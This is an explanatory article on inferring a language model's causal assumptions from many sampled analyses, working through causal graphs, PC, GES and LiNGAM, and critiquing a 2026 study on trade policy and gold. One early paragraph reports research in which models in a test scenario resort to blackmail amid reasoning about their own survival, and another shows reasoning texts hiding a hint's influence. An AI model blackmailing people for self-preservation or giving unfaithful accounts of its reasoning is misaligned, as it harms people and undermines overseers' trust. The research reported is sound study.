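# Recovering a language model's causal assumptions from the analyses it writes

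## What the method tries to recover, and the ideas it rests on

Causality elicitation is a method for identifying the causes and effects that a large language model assumes, using only texts the model has written. *Causality Elicitation from Large Language Models* (Kameyama, Kato and colleagues, 2026) introduced it with an example from trade policy, in which a model wrote 100 analyses of how President Trump's deal-making in his second term could affect Japan's economy after 2026. The analyses cover tariffs, export controls, a volatile yen and Japanese investment in the American car industry. A reader such as a trade ministry official might want to know what the model assumes about cause and effect, for example whether it attributes the investment to tariffs, rules on local content or something else.

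Reading one of the analyses would not settle this, because the model could have answered the same request with a different text, which might leave out the yen or explain the investment another way. Even when a text gives a reason, that reason may have had little to do with what the model wrote next. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this on the reasoning that some models write before they answer. Using a scenario in which models sometimes resort to blackmail, they took 20 reasoning texts that ended in blackmail from each of four models, and had the model continue afresh 100 times from each sentence. Sentences about the model's own survival read like the motive, yet the outcomes hardly changed when that content disappeared from the text altogether. Sentences that laid out a plan had more effect. Macar and colleagues conclude that studying a single text is inadequate,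 and that researchers should look at the range of texts a model could produce from the same prompt. An analysis of trade policy is a different kind of text, but it is also only one of many the model could have written.

A hundred texts bring the opposite problem, since nobody can hold them all in mind. The official needs something compact enough to dispute, and a diagram of events joined by arrows is a good candidate. An economist can go through thirty events arrow by arrow and object to the ones that look wrong. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) remark in *Causal Inference in Statistics* that a reader picks up the same information faster from a graph than from equations. People who oversee models have a similar need. Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, point to medicine and law, where a model's confident errors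 do real damage, and argue that the people affected want an account in concepts they recognise. Kameyama and colleagues present their own graph only as a "hypothesis map" for experts to check.

### Many texts from one prompt

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps, as the survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) sets out:

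P(w₁, …, wₙ | prompt) = P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | prompt, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

A program could always take the most probable next token, which is called greedy decoding. According to the researchers' guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), this would in principle produce the same text every time, and the text would be dull and repetitive. Most systems instead use sampling, which draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw picks less probable tokens. At temperature τ, the program in effect raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 0.94 and 0.06, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 0.67 and 0.33.

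When the prompt is fixed, sampled documents differ only because of these draws, so the method has no other variation to work with. There may be less variation than one would expect. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, at temperature 1, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. The average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests.

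That comparison makes the finding look stronger than it is, though. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked at pairs of answers that give different ideas in response to the same request, and between 20% and 32% of those pairs also pass 0.8. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same question, but not all of it, since the pairs in the original study pass the threshold two to three times as often.

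Schaeffer and colleagues tallied the ideas in models' responses, which is more informative than a similarity score for a method that counts mentions. They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and labelled what each response compares time to. A river appears in 80.5% of them and a weaver in 13.6%, while 23 other comparisons appear in fewer than seven responses each. If analyses of trade policy are at all similar, a few events will appear in nearly every document and many others in almost none. Counting mentions can't show which other events go with one that appears in every document, and there is very little to count when an event appears in only 3% of them.

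### Causal graphs

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from A to B means that A directly causes B. Whether a cause counts as direct depends on what else is in the diagram, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains. For example, if someone adds carmakers' profit margins, an arrow from tariffs to investment may become a path that runs through those margins. Most methods also require that following the arrows never leads back to the starting point.

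What makes such a graph useful for inference is that its shape restricts the patterns that data can show. The restrictions concern conditional independence. A and C are independent given B if, once someone knows B, learning A tells them nothing more about C:

P(C | A, B) = P(C | B)

Three small patterns are enough to see how this works, and the examples are those of *Causal Inference in Statistics*.

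In a chain, one thing causes a second, which causes a third. For example, a light switch closes a circuit, which lights a bulb. The switch's position and the bulb's state vary together, but someone who already knows that the circuit is closed learns nothing more about the bulb by looking at the switch.

In a fork, two things share a common cause. Hot weather raises both ice-cream sales and violent crime, so over a year the two rise and fall together although neither affects the other. Among days with the same temperature, the connection disappears. If nobody has recorded the temperature, it is a hidden common cause, and ice-cream sales and crime will look connected in the data with no recorded variable to explain why.

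A collider is the reverse arrangement, in which two causes have a common effect. Suppose a college gives scholarships to all applicants who are musical or have high grades. Half the applicants are musical, half have high grades, and the two traits are unrelated. All the scholarship holders with lower grades are then musical, compared with only half of those with high grades. Looking only at scholarship holders creates a strong relation between two traits that are unrelated among applicants.

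In both a chain and a fork, the two outer variables are associated, but the association disappears once the middle variable is known. In a collider, the outer variables are independent and become associated once the middle variable is known. Patterns of independence can therefore distinguish a collider from the other two structures but not a chain from a fork, so they sometimes reveal the direction of an arrow but often cannot.

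An arrow also implies something about what would happen if somebody stepped in. To intervene on a variable is to set its value from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. The notation is

P(Y | do(X = x))

for the probability of Y after setting X to x, as opposed to P(Y | X = x), the probability of Y in cases where X happens to be x. The ice-cream example shows the difference, and *The Effects of Interventions*, a later chapter of the same book, uses it for that purpose. On days when ice-cream sales happen to be low, crime tends to be low too, because those days are cold. If the city shut every ice-cream shop, crime would stay as it was, since closing shops does not change the weather. On the graph, the intervention erases the arrow from temperature to ice-cream sales and leaves the rest alone. Nothing in the idea requires a human hand. An intervention is any suitably independent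 outside process, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* puts it.

The sampled analyses contain no interventions of this sort on the events they mention, so whoever runs the method has to infer the causal arrows from which events come up.

### Three graphs that need not agree

Talk of "the model's causal graph" can run together three different things. The names that follow are labels of convenience and not established terms.

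The mention graph shows whether a document that mentions one event is more or less likely to mention another, given which of the other events it mentions. The procedure estimates this graph by recording in a table which events each document mentions, then running causal discovery on the table. The assumed graph contains the causal relations that the model relies on when it explains, predicts or advises, though relying on them may not amount to believing them. The real-world graph contains the causal relations that actually hold.

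An invented version of the Japanese case shows how all three differ. Suppose all 100 texts mention tariffs, since the topic nearly requires it. Half of the texts include a passage on the car industry that nearly always mentions both American local-content rules and new Japanese plants in the United States. The other half mention neither. The mention graph then has a single link, between the rules and the plants. Tariffs have no links because every text mentions them, so their presence cannot vary with that of anything else.

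Now suppose someone asks the model what would happen if Washington dropped the tariffs, and it predicts fewer plants. Its forecast doesn't change when it is told instead that Washington has dropped the local-content rules. The assumed graph therefore has an arrow from tariffs to plants and none from the rules, and an analyst who took the mention graph for the assumed graph would be wrong about what the model assumes about tariffs. Suppose also that the carmakers had settled on their sites years earlier to save on shipping. Then neither tariffs nor rules lead to the plants in the real-world graph, and an analyst who took the assumed graph for the real one would be wrong about why the carmakers built the plants.

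So the method has to infer the model's assumptions from what its analyses mention. That is enough for an official who only wants to check the model's advice, but anyone hoping to learn about the Japanese economy also has to infer from those assumptions how the economy works.

Kameyama and colleagues state that the graph does not guarantee real-world causality and that any final causal claim requires external data and expert judgement. But they add that similar arguments in the economic literature lend credibility to the mechanisms in their graph. That seems weak support, since a model trained on such literature would be likely to repeat its arguments whether or not they were right.

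The step from mentions to assumptions is more delicate and gets less attention. Kameyama and colleagues say that readers should interpret the graph as causality encoded in the model, but their limitations section makes a different claim, that its edges "primarily reflect conditional co-occurrence". The prompt gives some reason to connect the two claims, because it tells the model to keep in mind "what causes what and what happens as a result". Text written to that instruction will plausibly mention causes alongside their effects.

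However, the table records only whether a text mentions an event, so a document arguing that tariffs will weaken the yen can produce the same entries as one arguing that they won't. Events can also appear together because of a response's format. In the metaphor data of Schaeffer and colleagues, 132 of the 750 responses offered several metaphors to choose from, and 26 of the 37 comparisons never occurred in a response that committed to just one. Those comparisons appear together because some models tend to answer with a list, which doesn't indicate an opinion about causes.

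### Outputs only

Causal graphs play several roles in interpretability, the study of how AI models arrive at their outputs. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues group these roles by what the graph represents. In mechanistic interpretability, the nodes are parts of the network, such as neurons or attention heads, and the arrows show how those parts produce some behaviour. Other researchers usually begin with a graph drawn by an expert and estimate how much a concept in the input affects the model's prediction. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues infer the graph, which runs from the input text through the concepts the model perceives to its classification. To get enough data, they have the model rewrite texts, changing one concept and keeping the others as steady as possible.

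Causality elicitation is closest to this last approach, but it only samples documents and counts, without altering anything. It also does not look inside the network, so an auditor who can only send prompts to a model can still use it. Kameyama and colleagues point out that the later steps also work on existing documents, in which case the graph describes the causal assumptions of whoever wrote them.

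The method misses anything that shapes the text without appearing in it. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that researchers should by default look for a model's reasoning in its changing internal states, and should not treat the written steps as a faithful record. The problem remains even if that position is too strong. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a remark that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer, and selected 40 questions on which the remark raised the rate of that answer by more than ten percentage points. For each question they chose a reasoning text that ended in the professor's answer and never mentioned the professor. The hint still biased the reasoning, and the bias built up gradually from sentence to sentence. Across their texts, the word "Wait", which often marks a second thought, appeared 30%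 less often when the model had seen a hint. A table of mentions would have no column for this kind of influence. The influence would act as a hidden common cause, and could make events correlate in the table even if the model does not connect them when it predicts or advises.

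## The five-step procedure and its two case studies

Kameyama and colleagues use a five-step procedure. A language model writes many documents on one topic, and a model then lists the events in each document. Third, a clustering program groups the descriptions that seem to refer to the same event. The fourth step produces a table of which documents mention which events, and the fifth runs causal discovery on that table. Language models handle the material at least three times, since one also names the groups, and any of those passes can add assumptions that the original documents did not contain.

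### From a prompt to lists of events

Both case studies used 100 documents. The prompt instructs the model to write as an analyst and to keep in mind "what causes what", and in the Japanese study it sets the date as January 2026. Without the instruction about causes, some of the texts might have only listed recent trade measures, leaving few causal claims to extract. But with it, the texts show how the model writes when prompted for a causal story. Kameyama and colleagues acknowledge that such documents can reflect omissions and "prompt-dependent biases".

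In the second step a language model reads each document and returns a list of short event descriptions, which a program then tidies into a standard format. Suppose the 37th document contains this invented sentence: "If Washington tightens the rules of origin for cars when it reviews the USMCA, Toyota and Honda will move more production to the United States." The USMCA is the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, and rules of origin set how much of a car must come from those countries for it to avoid duties. One reasonable extraction has two events:

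- USMCA review tightens rules of origin for cars
- Japanese carmakers move production to the United States

Another has only one event, "tighter rules of origin push Japanese carmakers to move production". The extraction prompt makes this second result more likely because it asks for the outcome in the event's name. Including the outcome helps the reader, since "the yen falls" is much more useful than "the yen moves". But when the outcome is a further event with its own causes, the model's claim about cause and effect ends up inside a single column of the table. Causal discovery cannot find the claim there because it looks for relations between columns.

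*Mining Natural Language Internet Data for Causality* (2026), which collects causal claims from the web, makes the opposite choice. Its prompt for rewriting events forbids descriptions from stating what the event causes or what caused it. Automated checks then reject any description that includes material from the other half of the causal claim or keeps less than 60% of the content words in the source. The project used these model-written descriptions only for comparison, and its released graph relies on a rule-based program. Still, the prompt's rule is right for a method that needs causes and effects to be separate variables, and Kameyama and colleagues could adopt it by changing a few lines of their prompt.

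### Grouping the descriptions

A hundred documents will describe the same event in dozens of ways, so the third step has to decide which descriptions belong together. A program converts each description into an embedding, which is a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then applies k-means, a standard clustering method. K-means starts with K provisional centres and assigns each description to the nearest one. It moves each centre to the average of the descriptions assigned to it, assigns the descriptions again, and continues until nothing changes. The procedure tries to make this sum small:

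Σᵥ ‖x(v) − μ(f(v))‖²

Here x(v) is the embedding of description v, f(v) is the group that v belongs to, and μ(f(v)) is the centre of that group.

Whoever runs the method sets a maximum for K, such as 30. The Japanese study has exactly 30 canonical events, so the cap probably determined how finely the study divides its subject. K-means also assigns every description to the nearest centre, even if the description resembles no other.

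A language model then names each group after reading about five of the descriptions closest to the group's centre. If each of 100 documents listed ten events, the 30 groups would average 33 descriptions each, so the model would name each group without seeing most of its descriptions. In the invented example, the description about moving production would probably join the group that the published list calls "Japanese FDI in U.S. auto sector increases significantly" (FDI is foreign direct investment). The original sentence did not mention investment or call the change significant.

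Kameyama and colleagues note that grouping trades false merges, which combine different events, against missed merges, which leave one event under two labels. Simple arithmetic shows how each kind of error would change the graph.

False merges can weaken a correlation and hide its source. Suppose 30% of documents mention local-content rules and the same 30% mention new car plants, so the correlation is 1. Rules on government purchasing also appear in 30% of documents, independently of the other two. If the program merges the two kinds of rule, the combined event appears in 51% of documents, because 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51. Its correlation with new plants is only 0.64, and readers can't tell from the table that this comes entirely from the local-content rules.

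A missed merge can create a false link. Suppose 60 of 100 documents mention American export controls, 30 in a wording that goes into one group and 30 in a wording that goes into another. Each group's column then has 30 ones, and no document has a one in both. If the columns were independent, about nine documents would. The correlation is −0.43, far too strong to be chance in 100 documents, so causal discovery would connect the two columns, and a reader would see a link between two events that are really the same event.

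Kameyama and colleagues also say that whoever runs the method should specify whether a tariff in 2025 and the same tariff in 2027 count as one event or two. The choice matters for the trade official because a tariff might explain an investment that follows it, but can explain an earlier one only through expectations.

### The optional incremental method

The paper also offers a second way of grouping, which can refine the clusters. This method works through the documents in order and keeps a registry of canonical events that starts out empty. For each description, a program first searches the registry for similar entries. If it finds any, a language model decides whether the description matches one of them. If the program finds no similar entries or the model finds no match, the description becomes a new canonical event under its own wording.

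When there is a match, the program adds the description to that entry, and the model may propose a better name. The program then rewrites every earlier mention of the event under the new name. Suppose the registry has an entry called "USMCA review tightens rules of origin for cars" and the next document mentions stricter rules for batteries. The model might accept the match and rename the entry "stricter content rules for vehicles and batteries". Earlier documents that mentioned the original event would then count as mentioning the broader one.

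This approach has advantages over k-means. It doesn't need a fixed number of groups, an unusual event can keep its own entry, and a model that reads two descriptions may notice a difference that their embeddings don't capture. However, the result depends on the order of the documents, and the algorithm can't split an entry or combine two existing ones, so a missed merge early on tends to stay. Repeated renaming could also gradually widen an entry, since the model that approves a new name doesn't have to check it against all the earlier descriptions.

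### From groups to a table

The fourth step fills in the document-event matrix. Let X(i, v) be 1 if document i contains description v and 0 if it doesn't. The entry for document i and canonical event c is then

Z(i, c) = max X(i, v), taken over all descriptions v with f(v) = c

Taking the maximum gives a document a 1 for an event if it uses any of the wordings in that group, whether once or ten times. In the published list, the tightening of the USMCA's rules of origin is event 20 and Japanese investment in the American car industry is event 2. If extraction produced these two events from the invented sentence, then Z(37, 20) = 1 and Z(37, 2) = 1. These entries don't record the words "if" and "will" or the claim that one event leads to the other. That claim can reappear in the graph only if enough other documents mention both events or neither.

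If extraction produced one event instead, row 37 gets a single 1, in whichever column the combined description is assigned to. So the same sentence may or may not count as evidence of a link, depending on how a model phrased a list.

Before the last step, the program removes any column that is the same in every row. An event that all 100 documents mention, like the tariffs in the earlier invented example, therefore does not appear in the graph.

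The fifth step applies three causal discovery algorithms to the table. PC, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, tests for conditional independence. GES, or greedy equivalence search, looks for the graph with the best statistical score. LiNGAM, the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model, infers the direction of arrows from the shape of the variables' distributions. Each algorithm produces a candidate graph over the same events.

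### Trade policy and gold

The first case study is about President Trump's policies and Japan. Kameyama and colleagues ran PC on a table of 100 documents and 30 events at a significance level of 0.1, so a test will find a dependence between two unrelated events about one time in ten. Researchers more often use 0.05, and the higher level keeps more links, including more false ones. From the resulting graph, they drew three mechanisms by which American policy could affect Japan's economy. They cited two Japanese reports that make similar arguments as support, one from the Japan Research Institute, a think tank, and one from JETRO, the government's trade promotion agency.

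The second study examines how American investment in AI could affect the price of gold, using 100 documents and 20 events. PC produced a graph with two main pathways, one macroeconomic and financial, the other through geopolitics and rivalry over technology. Both lead to an event about demand for gold, which Kameyama and colleagues call a hub. The graph also contains a cluster of events joined by lines without arrowheads. PC leaves a line undirected when the independences fit arrows in either direction, as with a chain and a fork, which imply the same independences.

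They describe this graph as "a conservative summary of conditional dependence" in the scenarios that the model produces, and point out that it separates the two pathways clearly even with so few events. The graph's readability is only weak evidence that it is right. The prompt asked about the price of gold, so most of the documents would probably lead to demand for gold, whatever the model assumes about the stages in between. People are also good at finding a story in a diagram whose labels come from an economic analysis. An easy check would be to shuffle each column of the table separately, which destroys any relation between events but keeps their frequencies, and then run PC again. If experts found the resulting graphs about as persuasive as the published one, its readability would be little reason to trust it.

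Kameyama and colleagues offer both graphs for experts to inspect, refute and refine. But an expert can refute a hypothesis only if it is stated clearly, and its clarity depends on what the events in the graph are.

### The thirty events

Readers can check this in the published vocabulary for the Japanese study. Event 1, "Monitor U.S. policy changes and economic actions through 2028," is advice to the reader. It presumably comes from the recommendations that analysts' reports tend to include, and an arrow between it and any other event would describe the layout of such reports. Event 17, "Japan's trade terms and exports are impacted", does not indicate whether exports rise or fall. A naming model might well produce a word like "impacted" if the descriptions it was summarising conflicted, though the wording could equally come from the documents.

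Several events overlap. Event 9 is about stricter export controls on China and their effect on Japanese businesses, and event 23 is about the United States tightening export controls on China, with a focus on technology. The first could hardly happen without something very like the second. Event 18, on stricter controls on technology and data components, may be a third version. Event 14 concerns localisation in American defence procurement, and event 28 concerns stricter "Buy American" rules for defence and federal purchases. These look like duplicates that should have been merged, which can create spurious links, although a document could also mention both events in a pair because it discusses the subject at length. Either way, a link between them would reveal little about the model's view of the economy.

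The most damaging problem is that many labels contain both a cause and its effect. Event 29 is "Tariff impacts may weaken JPY and increase volatility", where JPY is the yen. An official who wants to know whether the model expects tariffs to weaken the yen can find the answer by reading this label, without any causal discovery. In the graph, the same claim is a single point. At least eight of the 30 events have this form:

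| Event | Cause in the label | Effect in the label |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Broad American tariffs | Changes in global trade |
| 8 | Gas agreements with the United States | Lower energy import costs for Japan |
| 9 | Stricter export controls on China | Consequences for Japanese businesses |
| 10 | Trade tensions between the United States and China | Consequences for global supply chains |
| 13 | American tariffs | Threat to Japan's car industry and export margins |
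| 26 | Sanctions and disruptions | Higher oil prices and shipping costs |
| 27 | Interest rate differences and politics | Volatile exchange rate between dollar and yen |
| 29 | Tariffs | Weaker and more volatile yen |

Arrows to or from such events are difficult to interpret. If PC drew an arrow from event 4 (tariffs that affect trade) to event 29 (tariffs that affect the yen), part of the connection would hold simply because both labels mention tariffs. An intervention on event 29 is also ambiguous, since it could mean imposing tariffs, weakening the yen by other means, or changing how strongly the yen responds to tariffs. The demand hub in the gold study has the same defect because it also combines a cause with its effect. If that cause appears elsewhere in the graph as a separate event, a link from that event to the hub is close to a repetition.

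Kameyama and colleagues recognise part of this in their limitations section, where they say that extraction can mix events with states or mechanisms and give "uncertainty increases" as an example. They suggest adding a step that classifies each item by type. This could remove the advice in event 1, but event 29 would need splitting into two variables, which the stricter prompt in *Mining Natural Language Internet Data for Causality* is designed to do.

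Some of the events were also out of date. In event 11, the United States is considering whether to revive car tariffs under Section 232, which lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds. In event 22, it is considering a universal 10% tariff. Both tariffs had been in force for about nine months by January 2026, the date given in the prompt. A proclamation in the Federal Register, *Adjusting Imports of Automobiles and Automobile Parts Into the United States* (2025), imposed an extra 25% duty on imported cars from 3 April 2025. President Trump ordered the 10% tariff on 2 April, as Cornett (2025) reported in *Trump Signs Executive Order Imposing ‘Reciprocal’ Tariffs*. It applied from 5 April, according to the law firm Thompson Hine's *Trump Announces Reciprocal Tariffs on Over 60 Countries* (2025).

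The model's training data most likely ended before that April, so the model had been given the date but didn't know what had happened by then. Event 21 also looks dated. It is a prediction of more trade agreements with purchase commitments, but Japan and the United States had already published one in September 2025, according to a timeline from MAFF, Japan's agriculture ministry. That agreement set a basic tariff of 15% on Japanese goods and committed Japan to buying $8 billion a year of American products, including maize, soybeans and bioethanol.

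Outdated events don't count against the method as a way of finding out what a model assumes. A ministry relying on this model for advice would want to know that the model treats existing tariffs as a future possibility. But the ministry would learn this from the list of events, which is available after the third step, and the arrows add nothing to it. The arrows might even mislead, because a reader could take an arrow from "considers" tariffs to Japanese investment to mean that the threat of tariffs is what matters, when the model may simply have no information that the tariffs exist.

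### What the paper leaves out

Kameyama and colleagues do not name the model that wrote the documents, which is a serious gap in a study of what a model assumes, because nobody else can question the same model and compare its answers with the graph. They also show only the PC results, and for gold only part of those, although the procedure produces graphs from GES and LiNGAM too. The three algorithms rest on different assumptions, so a link that all of them found would deserve more confidence than a link from PC alone, but readers cannot tell which links all three found.

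The paper gives no error rates for extraction or grouping, and it does not test the procedure on documents whose causal structure is known in advance or report a second run. Kameyama and colleagues say that such stability checks are needed, and that experts should review the links that survive them. Another 100 documents would be easy to generate, but they would produce new clusters, so the second graph would have different events from the first and would be hard to compare with it directly. One solution would be to keep the original 30 cluster centres, assign each new description to the nearest one, and see which links return. A separate run with new clusters would then show how much the results depend on the grouping.

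Kameyama and colleagues' remaining limitations concern the table itself, which contains only zeros and ones. The tests in PC and the assumptions of LiNGAM are typically designed for continuous data. They propose using methods for discrete data, and methods such as FCI (fast causal inference) that allow for hidden common causes.

The table also omits the order in which a document mentions events. Kameyama and colleagues suggest that where the order of events in time is known, the algorithms could rule out arrows from later events to earlier ones. That order would have to come from dates or from what the text says about timing, because an analyst will often mention a fall in the yen before explaining what caused it. The only posted version of the paper, dated 4 March 2026, leaves the stability checks, the methods for discrete data and the comparison with outside data to future work.

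## What causal discovery can identify from a table of mentions

PC, GES and LiNGAM work only from the finished table and never use the documents behind it. An invented table with a known origin shows how much they could recover. Suppose a model writes about three events: new American tariffs (T), a weak yen (Y) and Japanese investment in American factories (F). Half of its documents mention tariffs. A document that mentions tariffs also mentions a weak yen with probability 0.8, and a document without tariffs does so with probability 0.2. Investment depends on the yen in the same way: its probability is 0.8 if the document mentions a weak yen and 0.2 if it doesn't. These are the expected counts in 100 documents:

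| | Investment mentioned | Investment not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs and weak yen | 32 | 8 |
| Tariffs only | 2 | 8 |
| Weak yen only | 8 | 2 |
| Neither | 8 | 32 |

Mentions in this example follow the chain T → Y → F. *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) explains that an arrow from one variable to another is a claim about an experiment. In a table of mentions, T → Y therefore means that adding a mention of tariffs to a document would make it more likely to mention a weak yen, whatever the model assumes about currencies.

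### PC on three events

PC starts with a line between every pair of events and deletes lines as it finds independences. *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning* (Colombo and Maathuis, 2012) sets out the steps. In the first round, PC tests each pair on its own. Investment appears in 34 of the 50 documents that mention tariffs and in 16 of the 50 that don't, so PC keeps the line between T and F. It also keeps the other two lines.

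In the next round, PC tests each connected pair again, given one other event that has a line to either of them. Among the 50 documents that mention a weak yen, investment appears in 32 of the 40 with tariffs and 8 of the 10 without, which is 80% in each group. Among the 50 that don't, it appears in 2 of the 10 with tariffs and 8 of the 40 without, which is 20% in each. T and F are independent given Y, so PC deletes the line between them and records Y as the event that separated them. With more events, it would condition on two at once, then three, until no event had enough neighbours left.

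This leaves T – Y – F, with no arrowheads. To add them, PC looks for trios in which lines connect the middle event to both outer events but no line connects the outer events to each other. If PC separated the outer events without using the middle one, the middle event must be a collider, with both arrows pointing into it. Here PC used Y to separate T and F, so Y is not a collider and the lines stay undirected.

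A better algorithm could not do more with this table, because two other stories produce exactly the same counts. In one, the model mentions investment in half its documents, a weak yen depends on investment, and tariffs depend on the yen, always with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. In the other, half the documents mention a weak yen, and tariffs and investment each depend on it. The expected share of documents with all three events is the same for every version:

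- T → Y → F: P(T) × P(Y | T) × P(F | Y) = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32
- T ← Y ← F: P(F) × P(Y | F) × P(T | Y) = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32
- T ← Y → F: P(Y) × P(T | Y) × P(F | Y) = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32

The other seven combinations match as well. These graphs form a Markov equivalence class, a set of causal graphs that imply the same conditional independences. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, gave an efficient graphical test for whether two models are equivalent. In Colombo and Maathuis's version, equivalent graphs have the same lines and the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes have no line between them. More documents would not help the trade official choose among the three stories.

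In the gold study, for example, undirected lines connect export controls on AI chips, tensions in the Taiwan Strait and record purchases of gold by central banks. An economist would probably rule out some directions at once, since central banks buying gold is an unlikely reason for export controls, but that judgement would rest on the economist's own knowledge rather than on the table.

### Where arrowheads come from

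Now suppose tariffs and investment each appear in half the documents, independently of each other. A weak yen appears in 80% of the documents that mention at least one of them and in 20% of those that mention neither. Investment then appears in 25 of the 50 documents with tariffs and 25 of the 50 without, so PC deletes the line between T and F in the first round, before it conditions on anything. The yen appears in 40 of the 50 documents with tariffs and 25 of the 50 without, and the same is true for investment. PC therefore keeps the lines joining T and F to Y, and draws T → Y ← F. No other loop-free graph of the three events implies this pattern, so with enough documents the directions are reliable if PC's assumptions hold.

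One collider can also settle the direction of other lines. Suppose a fourth event, higher import costs, depends only on the weak yen (Y). PC finds a line between Y and import costs, and finds that tariffs and import costs are independent given Y. An arrow from import costs into Y would make Y a collider between tariffs and import costs, which would contradict that independence. The arrow must therefore point from Y to import costs. PC applies this rule and a few similar ones until nothing changes.

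Every arrowhead in a PC graph depends on a collider, and PC identifies a collider by failing to find a correlation, which is weak evidence in a small sample. *How PC-based Methods Err* (Faltenbacher, Wahl et al., 2025) gives the example of a chain whose two links each have a strength of 0.2, so the effect from end to end is only 0.04. PC can easily miss an effect that small. It then deletes the line between the two ends without conditioning on the middle variable, and orients the chain as a collider.

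The same thing can happen with documents. If the probabilities in the chain from tariffs to the yen to investment are 0.65 and 0.35 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, the correlation between neighbours falls to 0.3, which 100 documents are usually enough to detect. But investment appears in about 27 of the 50 documents that mention tariffs and 23 of the 50 that don't, and a test at the 0.1 level would miss that difference in about three samples out of four. When the test misses it and PC keeps the other two lines, the graph has an arrow from investment to the yen, the reverse of the one in the chain that generated the table.

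Part of the published Japanese graph may depend on a test of this kind. Kameyama and colleagues report arrows into Japanese investment in the American car industry from two events, local sourcing in American defence procurement and broad American tariffs. If the graph has no line between those two events, PC may have directed the arrows because it found no correlation between them in 100 documents. The arrows are among the more interesting in the paper because they appear to explain the investment. Readers would need the test results to know how much the arrows depend on PC not finding a correlation that it could have missed.

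### What PC takes for granted

PC provably finds the right equivalence class if it has perfect information about independence and certain assumptions hold, including that the rows are independent draws from the same distribution. Economic data often violate this assumption, since this month's exchange rate depends on last month's. A hundred documents that a model writes separately from one prompt satisfy it almost by construction, which is an advantage of applying PC to such documents.

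PC also requires a graph without loops. A model might well assume that export controls increase tensions and that tensions lead to more export controls, but a graph without loops can't contain both arrows, so PC has to represent the feedback some other way.

Faithfulness, which is harder to judge, means that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. Suppose mentioning tariffs makes a document more likely to mention investment, but also more likely to mention a weak yen, which in turn makes it less likely to mention investment. If the two effects cancel exactly, mentions of tariffs and investment look unrelated even though one affects the other both directly and through the yen. The usual defence of assuming faithfulness is that exact cancellation would be a remarkable coincidence. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012) gives the technical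 version, that for common families of distributions the parameter values that cancel exactly have measure zero.

That defence works well for unlimited data but is much weaker for 100 rows, where near-cancellation looks the same as exact cancellation. Guarantees for finite samples need a stronger assumption, that every dependence the graph implies has some minimum size. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2012) finds that this assumption can be quite restrictive even with three variables.

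Tables of mentions can also break faithfulness without any coincidence. Suppose a model always mentions local-content rules and new car plants together, and both are correlated with a third event, such as lower exports from Japan. Once we know whether a document mentions the rules or the plants, the other adds no information, so exports are independent of the plants given the rules, and of the rules given the plants. PC therefore deletes both lines, leaving exports unconnected to two events that predict them well. The Japanese list has several near-duplicate events, which could produce a milder form of this error.

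PC's last assumption is that no two events share a hidden cause. *Learning high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with latent and selection variables* (Colombo, Maathuis and colleagues, 2012) gives an example that violates this assumption, in which one hidden factor affects variables 1 and 2, and another affects variables 2 and 3. Variables 1 and 3 are independent, so PC draws arrows from both into variable 2, though neither affects it. In documents, the hidden factors could be choices of angle, such as an interest in trade that brings up tariffs and the yen, and an interest in company strategy that brings up the yen and investment.

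### GES and LiNGAM

GES searches for the graph with the best score instead of running a series of independence tests. A common choice of score is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which in one form is

log L − (k/2) log n

where L is the probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the graph, k is the number of parameters and n is the number of documents. GES starts with no lines and keeps adding whichever one improves the score most. When no addition helps, it removes lines for as long as that improves the score. After each change, it moves to the whole equivalence class of the new graph, so it doesn't choose between graphs that the data cannot distinguish. Chickering (2002), in *Optimal Structure Identification With Greedy Search*, proved that such a two-phase search finds the right class in the limit of a large sample.

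In the original table, connecting T and Y raises log L by about 19.3, with a penalty of 2.3 for the extra parameter. Connecting Y and F has the same effect. A line between T and F would then add a penalty of 4.6 for two more parameters without improving the fit, so GES stops at T – Y – F, the same graph PC finds. The two chains and the fork each have five parameters and fit equally well, so their scores are identical. GES shares PC's assumptions about loops and hidden causes, and needs a condition close to faithfulness.

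LiNGAM is more ambitious, because it tries to find a direction for every arrow. Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues (2006), in *A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery*, assume that each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise:

xᵢ = Σⱼ bᵢⱼ xⱼ + cᵢ + eᵢ

The constant is cᵢ, and the weight bᵢⱼ is zero unless variable j directly causes variable i. The noise terms eᵢ must be continuous, independent of each other and non-Gaussian, meaning they don't follow a bell curve. The model excludes loops and hidden common causes but doesn't require faithfulness.

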